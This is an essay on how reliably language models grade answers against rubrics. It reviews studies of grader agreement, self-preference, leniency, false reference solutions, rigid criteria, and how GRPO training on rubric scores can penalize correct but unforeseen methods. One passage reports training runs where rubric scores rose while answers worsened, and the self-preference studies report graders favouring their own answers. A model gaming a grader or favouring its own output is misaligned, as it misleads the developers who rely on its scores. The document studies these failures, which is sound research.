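In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin tested how much the choice of model matters when the rubric stays the same. The 24 questions came from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, including physics, mathematics, civics and Chinese. A more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted the questions, official answers and any published criteria from the examination papers.

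Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each wrote a set of answers at low, medium and high reasoning effort, for six sets in total. Lin added one set of blank answers and one of official answers. The same two models, at the same three settings, then served as six graders. Each graded all eight sets three times, for a total of 8 × 6 × 3 × 24 = 3,456 grades.

The blank answers scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. For the models' answers, 95.6% of the variance in scores came from differences between answers and 0.2% from some graders being more generous than others. The remaining 4.3% came from particular graders scoring particular answers unusually high or low. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for one round of grading was 0.92.

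More reasoning effort improved Luna's answers by up to 14% of full marks, but more effort during grading changed either model's average grade by less than 1%. Six costlier graders, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores as the cheaper ones.

The 95.6% figure overstates how well the graders could distinguish answers to the same question. It covers 24 questions, so score differences caused by some questions being harder than others would count as variance between answers. On the essay questions, the six models' average scores differed by at most 4% of full marks. Lin could not determine whether the essays were equally good or the graders had missed differences between them.

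#### Removing the criteria and the official answer

The ICC was only 0.47 for the six of the 24 questions that had no published criteria. The graders' scores differed no more on these answers than on the others. The ICC was low because all the answers received similar scores, much as the NIH applications did in Pier and colleagues' study.

To separate the effect of the rubric from that of the questions, Lin took 12 questions that had detailed criteria and had the same six graders mark the same answers again with less guidance:

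| What the graders saw | ICC | Average score compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 1.6% of full marks higher |
| Neither | 0.628 | 7.4% of full marks higher |

Removing the criteria left the ICC almost unchanged, but the average gap between the highest and lowest grade for an answer grew from 12.2% to 14.5% of full marks, so the criteria may have made grading slightly more consistent. Also removing the official answer lowered the ICC sharply.

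Lin concludes that nearly all of the graders' consistency comes from having the official answer. A grader who has it can compare it with the answer being graded. A grader without it must first work out the solution, and different graders may reach different ones. The results for individual questions support this explanation. When the official answer was removed, the scores still separated good answers from bad ones about as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that the graders could solve themselves. On questions that required the official answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third of their original size. Reasoning effort also began to matter again, and graders set to low effort moved further from the original scores.

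The sample is small. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks for which the examiners publish no official answer, and the models' answers differed substantially on only five of the 12.

If criteria add little to agreement, a developer could remove those that prescribe a method without making scores much less consistent. This could help or hurt correct answers that the rubric didn't anticipate. In the slope example, a grader with only the official solution could notice that the energy solution also ends in 5 m/s and give it full marks, or could compare the two line by line and mark the energy solution down for leaving out the forces.

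#### Consistency without a check on validity

Lin's data cannot show which of these would happen, because no human marked the answers and the study did not examine correct answers that departed from the official solution. Its only external checks were the blank answers and the official ones. The slope rubric would pass both checks even though the energy solution would lose marks under it.

Lin also found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, and explains that they met more of the criteria. This was not a general preference for length, because Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's and earned about the same average score. A valid shortcut may score lower because it makes some of the expected steps unnecessary and so meets fewer criteria.

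### Comparing models' scores with experts' scores

Ma and colleagues tested whether models' scores match those of experts, which would make agreement between models more reassuring. They used 435 attempted proofs by three models, covering 145 problems from six mathematics competitions. A language model used each problem's reference answer, a complete proof, to write a rubric. The experts used these rubrics as a guide and were told to give credit for valid alternative methods.

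The researchers then had several models grade the proofs with different amounts of guidance. The table shows how many points, on the scale from 0 to 7, the scores of four of these models differed from the experts' scores on average:

| Grader | Rubric and reference answer | Rubric only | Reference answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
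| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

Here the rubric helped more than the reference answer, whereas in Lin's study the criteria added almost nothing. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Graders can often tell whether a response to a short exam question is right by comparing it with the official answer. A reference proof gives them one complete argument but doesn't show how many points an incomplete argument deserves.

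Lin measured whether different models' scores agreed with each other, while Ma and colleagues measured whether models' scores agreed with those of experts who had used the same rubric. A shared rubric can bring a model's score closer to an expert's even if the rubric divides the points badly.

Adding the experts' rubric to the reference answer reduced o3's average error by 0.37 points. When Ma and colleagues used a different rubric instead, the reduction was only 0.17 points if the original model had written the new rubric from the same prompt, and 0.13 points if o3 had written it. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on having the same rubric as the experts. The result also shows that two rubrics for the same problem can lead to different scores.

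#### Weak proofs that looked convincing

Without a rubric or reference answer, the models scored weak proofs too high. On proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many. But on proofs that experts had given 5 to 7 points, o3 gave 0.8 points less without the rubric and reference answer than with both.

One attempt at a problem from the Putnam Competition, an American contest for undergraduates, used an inequality that does not hold in general. With the rubric and reference answer, o3 identified the error and gave the proof 1 point. Without them, it rated the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. The researchers found that 16 of the 20 largest disagreements between the two conditions involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

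These results strongly support giving graders a solution, even though a solution may bias them against other methods. A grader without one can mistake fluent writing for a valid argument.

#### Valid proofs with low scores

ProofGrader, the most accurate grader in the study, combines five runs of o3 with the rubric and reference answer. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The researchers examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had differed from the experts' score by two points or more.

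Some of these proofs were valid. In one, DeepSeek R1 began with incorrect equations, abandoned them and solved the problem correctly. The experts judged the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the early mistakes and scored proofs like this one near zero. In another, o3 used coordinates to solve a geometry problem and mislabelled a point. ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the point as unproven, although the approach was valid.

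In these cases, the grader penalized false starts and small slips, and the rubric may not have been at fault. The experts also criticized the rubrics. For one olympiad problem, they compared a model-written rubric with the official one, which gave partial credit for proving a weaker version of the required bound. The model-written rubric gave credit for completing steps of the official solution, so a contestant who proved the weaker bound by another method could miss out on those points.

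### Favouring one's own answers

Lin found no sign that graders preferred answers resembling their own. Luna gave its own answers an average score of 87.4% and Sonnet's answers 88.6%, while Sonnet's averages for the two sets differed by only 0.3 percentage points. But because the six graders included only one model from each company, Lin could not distinguish a preference for a model's own company from the habits of that particular model.

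Other studies give less consistent results. In Ma and colleagues' study, o3, Gemini and DeepSeek R1 were each least accurate when grading their own proofs, even with the rubric and reference answer:

| Grader | Average error on o3's proofs | Average error on Gemini's proofs | Average error on R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
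| DeepSeek R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

A positive number means the grader scored too high on average. Only Gemini clearly favoured its own proofs. R1 was about as generous to Gemini's proofs as to its own, and o3 scored its own proofs too low. A model may grade its own proofs less accurately without favouring them, for example because it misses the same error it made when solving the problem.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own answers and sometimes increased it. However, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that model judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

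For scientific answers, the effect could raise or lower the scores given to unforeseen methods. A grader might give too much credit to an unusual argument that it would have used itself, or too little to one that no similar model would produce.

### Errors that repeated grading leaves in place

Lin also concludes that one grader is enough, because the ICC was about 0.92 for panels of every size from two to six. But that ICC measures the reliability of a single grader's score, so it should stay the same regardless of panel size. The reliability of the panel's average score rises with more graders, and by the Spearman-Brown formula it would be about 0.96 for two graders and 0.99 for six. One grader may still be enough for these questions, since single graders were already very consistent, but the flat ICC does not show that averaging is useless.

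Repeated grading was less effective on harder material. Ospanov and colleagues had models grade the 48 olympiad solutions once, and then 16 times with the most common score as the result. The models had the rubric and the reference answer. For four of them, the table shows their agreement with the experts and how far their scores were too high or too low on average:

| Model | Weighted kappa, one attempt | Weighted kappa, 16 attempts | Average error, one attempt | Average error, 16 attempts |
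|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | +2.24 | +2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | +1.73 | +1.81 |

The average errors barely changed, as the prediction about shared bias suggests. But the researchers had set the models to vary little between attempts, which also limits how much repeated grading can help.

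Even with the rubric and reference answer, none of the tested models reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, and without them the best model reached 0.53. The experts reached 0.76. These results show that Lin's near-perfect consistency doesn't extend to every kind of answer. Checking a long proof for a subtle error takes more than comparing a short response with an official answer.

A different procedure did help some models. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each score from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge how fair those arguments were. This raised Gemini's weighted kappa to 0.63 and reduced its average error from 1.35 points to 0.34. The rubric had not changed, so much of Gemini's original error must have come from how it graded. DeepSeek's kappa improved no more than it had with the best repeated-grading method.

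#### Leniency across model families

Models from different companies often make errors in the same direction. Ma and colleagues tested eight models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Without a rubric or reference answer, all eight scored answers too high, by averages of 0.9 to 3.9 points out of 7. With both, seven were still too generous on average, while o3's average error was almost zero. Averaging the other seven models' scores would not remove this shared bias.

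Similar leniency appears outside mathematics. *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that language models tend to give student essays higher marks than human markers do.

A model grader can be too generous on average and still mark down valid answers that use unusual methods. Such answers are probably rare, so their low scores would hardly affect the average. If a developer sees only that the grader is too lenient and makes it follow the rubric more strictly, these answers could score even lower.

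Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which let graders give equal credit to valid alternative approaches, with a strict one that penalized any departure from the rubric. The strict instruction made Gemini and the smaller model o4-mini less lenient and more accurate, but it made o3 less accurate, with scores 0.3 points too low on average. The researchers suggest that stronger models can match an alternative derivation to the rubric's steps, while weaker ones give too much credit under the flexible instruction. They did not report separate scores for proofs that used alternative methods, so the comparison does not show how many correct proofs of this kind lost points under the strict instruction.

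## Correct answers that the rubric did not foresee

A correct answer may reach the expected result by a method the rubric's writer did not foresee, as the energy solution to the slope problem does. It may also reach a result the writer had ruled out or never considered.

A correct answer that reaches the reference value by a new route may still lose points for skipping steps that have their own criteria. An answer with a new result contradicts the reference, so a grader can give it credit only by deciding that the reference is wrong.

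### Physics answers marked with true and false solutions

Will Yeadon and three colleagues at Durham University tested what graders do with a wrong reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, five language models marked 1,151 answers by GPT-3.5, an older model, each to a different question from British school exams and university textbooks. Three people had also marked the answers, and their majority mark served as the standard.

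Each model marked the answers under three conditions. In the blind condition it received only the question and the answer. In the other two it also received either the official solution or a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by having a model alter the official ones, for example by doubling the main value, flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten.

The table shows the average error as a share of the marks available. A grader that gives 1 mark out of 4 to an answer worth 3 has an error of 0.5.

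| Grader | Blind | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Every model marked more accurately with a true solution than with none, and much less accurately with a false one. Under false solutions, averaging the five models' marks reduced the error only from 0.320, the mean of their separate errors, to 0.316. This matches the prediction about shared bias, since all five models saw the same false solution.

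The human markers gave full marks to 652 of the answers. On these, the models' average errors were roughly 0.04 to 0.12 when they marked blind or with the true solution, and 0.29 to 0.60 when they marked with the false one. In five cases, all on questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it did not match the false solution. The working in these answers was sound, and the models could have checked it.

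More reasoning did not reliably protect against this. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before marking, its error under false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253, still well above its blind error. A related model that reasons at length by default had an error of 0.391, slightly worse than the original 0.369. The researchers suggest that it may have used its reasoning to compare the answer with the solution instead of checking the physics.

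#### The order of the answers

The false solutions harmed the ranking of the answers much less. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the models' averaged marks and the human marks was 0.85 blind, 0.89 with true solutions and 0.77 with false ones. With false solutions, the models gave good answers too few marks but still tended to give them more than bad ones.

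Some false references might therefore do less harm to a benchmark that only compares systems than to one with a pass mark. But the study had only one answer to each question, so the correlation was calculated across answers to different questions. It can't show whether a grader with a false solution would rank a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question, which is the comparison reinforcement learning depends on.

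#### Correct answers rejected with a true solution

All five models gave zero to 9 fully correct answers in the blind condition and to 12 when they had the true solution. But the number of worthless answers that got full marks from all five fell from 13 in the blind condition to 2 with the true solution.

Having the true solution helps a grader catch a wrong number but not recognize an equivalent answer. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. The textbook answer is 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to an answer of 9.361 yards, which is more precise. They also rejected reasonable estimates, such as of how many books a library could hold, and sound explanations in unexpected wording.

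The models had instructions to credit an alternative method if it was "clearly correct", but also to compare the answer with the solution and be strict about what earned credit. The instruction to credit alternatives was not enough to prevent these mistakes, although the study did not compare results with and without it.

Disagreement between graders can reveal other errors. In the blind condition, the fifth of answers on which the models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total marking error, so those answers could be sent to human markers. But this check would miss a correct answer that every model gave zero, because the models agreed on it.

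#### Exams, plots and essays

The Durham researchers also had the models mark 771 answers to the university's own exam questions without the solutions, which the department does not release. Compared with the question setters' marks, the models' averaged marks had an error of 0.216 and a rank correlation of 0.70.

The three models that accepted images also marked 1,400 scientific plots on a scale from 0 to 5. Their rank correlations with human markers were between 0.84 and 0.91. The task was fairly constrained, since the models had the notebook that led up to each plot and a description of a good plot.

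The models ranked 275 short essays about the history and philosophy of physics, grouped into 55 scripts, and their ranking was almost unrelated to the human one. The correlation was 0.09 without guidance and −0.04 with a marking scheme. Adding sample essays with their human marks cut the average error from 12.9 to 3.2 points out of 100, but the correlation was still only 0.03. The models had learned the typical marks from the samples and gave nearly every essay a mark close to the average.

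This is weak evidence about unusual arguments, because the human markers did not agree on the order either. Their average correlation with one another was 0.05, and the ICC for a single marker was 0.035. DeepSeek-V3.2's repeated rankings correlated at more than 0.8, so its standard was stable, but we can't tell from these data whether that standard was good.

### False solutions and incomplete ones

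A rubric that omits a valid method is incomplete but not false. In the slope example, the reference answer of 5 m/s is correct, and the energy solution gives the same value. If someone doubled the reference value to 10 m/s, as in the Durham experiment, both the force and energy solutions would contradict it. The experiment would then show whether the grader relies on the reference, but not whether it scores one method higher than the other.

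False solutions are thus a better model of unforeseen results. If experts believe that a quantity is 2 and it is really 9/4, the grader's reference is wrong. The true-solution condition is closer to an unforeseen route, but the match is loose. Most of the questions were worth one or two marks, which leaves little room for a long alternative derivation, and the researchers did not record which answers used a different method. They also note that GPT-3.5 may have answered in ways that suited the models marking it.

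The Durham false solutions may also be easier to detect than real mistakes. A strong model can find a factor-of-ten error in a school physics problem by doing the calculation itself. An expert's mistaken belief about a research question usually comes with good arguments, and there may be no quick calculation to show that it is wrong.

### Graders that overrule the reference

In the Durham study, the models relied too heavily on the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite problem. They took questions from four collections, including the science question set SciQ, and replaced the reference answers with false ones. For a question about what Iceland is made up of, for instance, they changed the reference from "volcanoes" to "glaciers". Thirteen language models then judged two answers to each question, one matching the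 true reference and one matching the false one.

Lee and colleagues instructed the models to judge answers by the reference, so they counted a model as wrong whenever its judgment departed from the reference. By that standard, GPT-4o was right in 98.5% of cases on SciQ with the original references, but in only 49.8% when the researchers replaced the reference with a random answer of the same type.

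That average hides two different decisions. A grader might refuse to accept a false answer even though it matches the false reference. Or it might accept a true answer that the false reference contradicts. Only the second would rescue an unforeseen correct answer. The figures for five of the models on SciQ separate the two:

| Grader | True answers marked wrong, random false reference | True answers marked wrong, plausible false reference | Matching false answers accepted, random | Matching false answers accepted, plausible |
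|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 93.7% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B (reasoning version) | 74.6% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 63.5% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 97.3% |

GPT-4o mostly rejected the false answer as false, but it rejected the true one too. GPT-5 followed the reference almost perfectly, so it marked 92 to 99% of the true answers wrong in each of the four collections. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the most true answers, more than half of them when the reference was false but plausible.

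The results conflict with the Durham study less than they seem to, because in both, the strongest graders usually gave no credit to a correct answer that contradicted the reference. A model that is better at following instructions may also be worse at judging answers that whoever wrote the instructions did not expect.

#### When graders defer and when they overrule

Lee and colleagues found that models departed from the reference more often when it was absurd or named someone famous, and when the fact was stable and well known. They followed it more closely on facts that change quickly, which they were less likely to have learned firmly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced these departures but did not eliminate them. Asking it to reason first made it depart more often from random references and less often from plausible ones.

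A grader is thus most likely to overrule a reference when it has memorized the right answer and the reference looks ridiculous. Many of the Durham questions required calculation rather than recall, and the false solutions looked ordinary except for a different number. A model that gave only a mark had little opportunity to redo the calculation, and it graded by the false solution.

A grading model is poorly equipped to recognize an unforeseen research result, because it can't have learned something that nobody knew when it was trained. What it did learn about the question, if anything, is probably the same belief that the rubric's author held. Lee and colleagues tested a similar situation by using a model's own mistaken answer as the false reference. On one collection of general-knowledge questions, the models followed these references about as well as they followed true ones, since the references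 agreed with what the models had already learned.

### Criteria that demand one method

A correct answer that takes an unforeseen route can lose points even if the reference answer is right and the grader makes no mistakes. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) name this fault in a taxonomy of nine rubric faults, based on 255 expert critiques of 85 rubrics. The nine include vague language, missing criteria and criteria that reward length or keywords.

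A criterion is called "rigid" if it is stricter or narrower than the question. For example, it may require a particular tool, method or structure when several would do. If the task is to write a program that reads a data file, the rubric should not require one specific software library unless the question does.

Four of the five criteria in the slope rubric are rigid by this test. The FrontierScience criterion that gives a point for using only two terms of the sum is probably rigid too.

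Aich and colleagues also looked for ways to detect such faults before anyone uses the rubric. One is a measure from personnel testing, for which a panel votes on whether each criterion is essential:

**Content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel**

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential and −1 if nobody does. Suppose five physicists who know both methods assess the slope rubric. All five call the correct speed essential, which gives 1, and none calls any of the four steps about forces essential, which gives −1 for each. The rubric's average is (1 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.6, a clear sign that it rewards steps a correct answer doesn't need.

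The researchers used a language model to play five experts on each panel. They took 60 human-written rubrics for office and programming tasks and rewrote half the criteria in each to demand an exact wording, format or method that the task did not require. The average ratio fell by 0.87 for the office tasks and by 0.42 for the programming tasks. The measures detected a problem more easily than they identified its type, and often failed to distinguish rigid criteria from ones that assessed the wrong thing altogether.

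This check can overlook the same methods that the rubric's author overlooked. If all five physicists think of forces first, they may vote for every step, and the average ratio will be a perfect 1. Five experts played by one model are especially likely to overlook the same method. The experiment planted crude restrictions that a panel could recognize from the task description, but a panel can notice a missing method only if one of its members thinks of it.

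Aich and colleagues introduced the rigid criteria themselves, so their experiment does not show how common such criteria are in real rubrics. They also found that in 10 of the 48 original rubrics that they could score, the experts who wrote them had tended to give more points to the less essential criteria.

#### Form and substance in a law exam

Human examiners can also disagree about whether a criterion requires a particular form. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusions on both parts of a question. The candidate explained the exception for people acting in good faith but did not name the section of the law that contains it. One examiner gave the answer 1 point because he or she considered the reasoning unusable without the citation. The other two gave it 7 or 8 because they thought the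 analysis was good. Three language models placed the answer one tier lower than those two examiners did, in the tier for reasoning that is acceptable but not good.

The examiners in this case disagreed about what the rubric was for, though nobody disputed that the conclusions were correct. More careful reading would not resolve that disagreement. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, recommends that rubrics include separate paths for alternative answers, but this only helps with alternatives the rubric writer has thought of.

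### Results that experts did not expect

Several results from 2026 contradicted what specialists had believed for decades. None of them was an answer to a benchmark question, and no rubric was involved. But it is easy to see what a rubric based on expert opinion would have rewarded if someone had asked the question a year earlier:

| Question | Expected answer | Correct answer | What settled it |
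|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps does it take to find three numbers that sum to zero in a list of *n*? | About *n*² | At most about *n*^1.9992 | An algorithm with a computer-checked proof |
| How many steps does it take to find the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network? | About *n*³ | At most about *n*^2.9995 | The same algorithm, through known reductions |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 2 | 9/4 | A computer-checked proof, and new proofs by people of the upper bound |
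| How many pairs of *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | Barely more than *n* | At least *n*^1.014 for infinitely many *n* | A proof that constructs the points |

#### Three numbers that sum to zero

The first two questions are 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). Computer scientists had assumed that the textbook methods for both were essentially the best possible, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

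The improvement is tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, *n*² is only about 1.7% larger than *n*^1.9992, before allowing for the new program's more complicated steps. A grader could not have confirmed that the exponent was below 2 by running the program against the old one, only by checking the proof.

The case also shows that part of a reference answer can stay valid when its conclusion fails. A typical exam question in this field asks students to prove that some problem is hard by giving a reduction, which shows that a fast method for that problem would also give a fast method for 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the same reduction is an algorithm for 3SUM if the other problem turns out to be easy. They found a fast method for one of these supposedly hard problems, which involves counting triangles in a network, and the existing reductions turned it into a fast method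 for 3SUM.

A rubric might have given points for a correct reduction and more points for concluding that the triangle problem could not be solved faster. An answer that made the new argument would have earned only the points for the reduction. A careful rubric writer would have kept the second criterion true by adding "assuming the 3SUM hypothesis". But a grader could still have rejected an answer that claimed to refute the hypothesis, because many specialists regarded the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. The two researchers had themselves tried similar approaches without success.

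#### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the obvious way takes about *n*³ steps. Since the result has *n*² entries, no method can take fewer than about *n*² steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that any method can approach. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that it is at most 2.81, and others had lowered that bound to about 2.371 by 2024.

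Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI claims its models proved that the exponent is 9/4, by finding a method with that exponent in October and showing in November that no method can do better. For matrices with 1,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2 would mean 1 million steps, while 9/4 means about 5.6 million.

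Here the trend in the evidence was also misleading. Decades of steady improvement made 2 look like the natural end point, so a grader judging plausibility would have had good reason to mark 9/4 wrong. Maier notes that the known lower bounds had barely moved in that time, so the expectation did not rest on a proof. A rubric could accurately have listed 2 as "the conjectured value", but listing it as "the value" would have been a guess.

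#### Points one unit apart

The last question in the table concerns Paul Erdős's conjecture that no arrangement of points could do much better than a square grid. OpenAI reports that its model disproved this conjecture, which mathematicians had widely believed for decades. The model's proof showed that the exponent was above 1 but did not establish by how much, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that it could be at least 1.014. Under a rubric that required an explicit exponent, the model's proof would have lost a point even if the rubric's author had accepted the surprising conclusion.

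#### Insulin antibodies

Peer reviewers have also rejected correct results that contradicted accepted knowledge. In the 1950s, Rosalyn Yalow and Solomon Berson found that patients treated with insulin develop antibodies to it. Many immunologists thought the insulin molecule was too small to cause this. Yalow recounted in her 1977 Nobel lecture that *Science* rejected the paper and that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* did too at first. The second journal accepted it only after the researchers removed "insulin antibody" from the title and showed that what they had found met a textbook definition of an antibody. The work led to a method for measuring tiny amounts of hormones in blood, for which Yalow shared a Nobel Prize.

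When Yalow and Berson submitted their paper on insulin antibodies, a rubric could have included the criterion "recognizes that insulin does not provoke antibodies", and every grader would have applied it in the same way. The evidence could not settle the question by itself, as a mathematical proof could, because the reviewers had to agree on what counted as an antibody. Yalow and Berson could negotiate that with the editors, which is usually impossible for someone whose answer is graded by a fixed rubric.

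### New routes to the same results

These results also provide clear examples of unforeseen routes, because other researchers soon proved some of them in different ways. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method to compute only the entries it needs. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) solves 3SUM for whole numbers without multiplying any matrices.

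The algorithm starts from the binary form of the numbers. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 8 is 1000, so they have no 1 in the same position. Their sum, 13, is 1101, which has 1s in exactly the positions where either number has one. For pairs like this, adding the numbers is the same as combining two sets of positions, and there is a fast way to search for sets that combine in this way. Most pairs overlap, as 5 (0101) and 1 (0001) do, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random in a way that preserves the sums it is looking for. It repeats this until a matching pair is likely to have come out without an overlap.

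Suppose a rubric based on the first proof gave points for reducing the problem to triangles in a network, adapting the matrix method and bounding the number of operations. The second proof would miss most of the points for the first two. The second proof is slightly weaker in that it relies on random choices, which the first does not. But it is about five pages long, and its approach also works for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of values with a given sum, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as an open question. Chan and colleagues write that the earlier approach does not seem to extend to that problem.

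The same thing happened with matrix multiplication. OpenAI's October proof showed that a method with exponent 9/4 exists but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one explicitly. Like Strassen's method, it splits large matrices into blocks and applies the same identity to the blocks repeatedly. A rubric based on the first proof would have had no points for the construction, although many readers would consider it the more useful argument.

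In both examples, a grader could see that the final theorem matches the reference. Correct answers that take an unforeseen route are therefore easier to recognize than those that reach an unforeseen result, as long as the rubric lets the grader judge the argument on its own merits. The grader still has to check the proof, since a faulty one can end with a true theorem.

### What the cases cannot measure

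Famous surprises show that experts can agree on a wrong answer and that a sound argument can use an approach nobody expected, but not how often either happens. People remember these cases because they were surprising, and nobody compiles a similar list of questions on which expert opinion was right.

The Durham study allows a rough estimate for simple questions. When grading with the true solution, all five models gave zero to 12 of the 652 fully correct answers, or 1.8%. That figure leaves out correct answers that lost only some of their marks or got zero from only some of the models. It also includes answers rejected over rounding or wording, so it doesn't measure how often the models rejected new methods. The rate may well be higher for research questions, because they can be solved in more ways and their reference answers are less certain.

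Most answers that contradict a good reference are wrong, so it is hard to notice when a grader rejects a correct one. Maier mentions that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts, none of which had a computer-checked proof, because of a sign error. Suppose 1,000 answers contradict their references and 10 of them are correct. A grader that marks them all wrong is right 99% of the time on these answers, yet it rejects every correct one. Recognizing all ten would barely change its overall accuracy.

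## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores

Researchers have trained models on rubric scores in medicine, science and research planning. They found real improvements, but in some runs the rubric score kept rising while the answers got worse. They have much less evidence on whether this training makes models stop using correct methods that the rubric leaves out.

### One training update

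Most of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, usually 8 or 16, and a grader scores each one with the rubric. The algorithm then converts each score into an "advantage", which compares the answer with the rest of its group. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, give the formula:

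**Advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores**

The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The further an advantage is from zero, the larger the adjustment, up to a limit on how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose a model writes eight correct answers to a question. Seven use the conventional method and score 0.8. The eighth uses a method that the rubric's author did not foresee and scores 0.2. The mean is 5.8 ÷ 8 = 0.725, so the conventional answers are 0.075 above it and the unforeseen one is 0.525 below it. The variance is (7 × 0.075² + 0.525²) ÷ 8 = 0.0394, which gives a standard deviation of 0.198. The advantages are:

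- **Each conventional answer:** 0.075 ÷ 0.198 = +0.38
- **The unforeseen answer:** −0.525 ÷ 0.198 = −2.65

A much smaller penalty would do the same harm in this update. If the unforeseen answer had scored 0.79 instead of 0.2, its distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both be sixty times smaller, so the advantages would still be +0.38 and −2.65.

This happens only because the seven conventional answers tie. If their scores were spread evenly from 0.65 to 0.95, an unforeseen answer that scored 0.79 would have an advantage of only −0.09, while one that scored 0.2 would have an advantage of −2.39. Small penalties therefore matter most on questions where the model already gives the expected answer reliably.

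The advantages also depend on how many answers in the group use the unforeseen method:

| Unforeseen answers among eight | Advantage of each unforeseen answer | Advantage of each conventional answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The rarer the method becomes, the more heavily the algorithm penalizes each answer that uses it. But when no answer in a group uses it, all eight scores tie and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model uses a method 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight won't include it. The rubric then rarely penalizes the method, but training on the groups without it doesn't make it more common either.

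Random grading errors, by contrast, favour no method on average, though they still slow training. Suppose the grader mistakenly gives one of the eight answers a score of 0.2, and each answer is equally likely to be the one misgraded. The expected advantage of every answer is then (7 × 0.378 − 2.646) ÷ 8 = 0.

### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues showed that rubric rewards can improve a model. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their science questions and on a similar set of medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For comparison, they trained other copies with the same grader but no rubric, and the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10.

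The looser of the two methods, in which the grader gives one overall rating, produced the best results. Compared with training without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. Both figures are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 43%.

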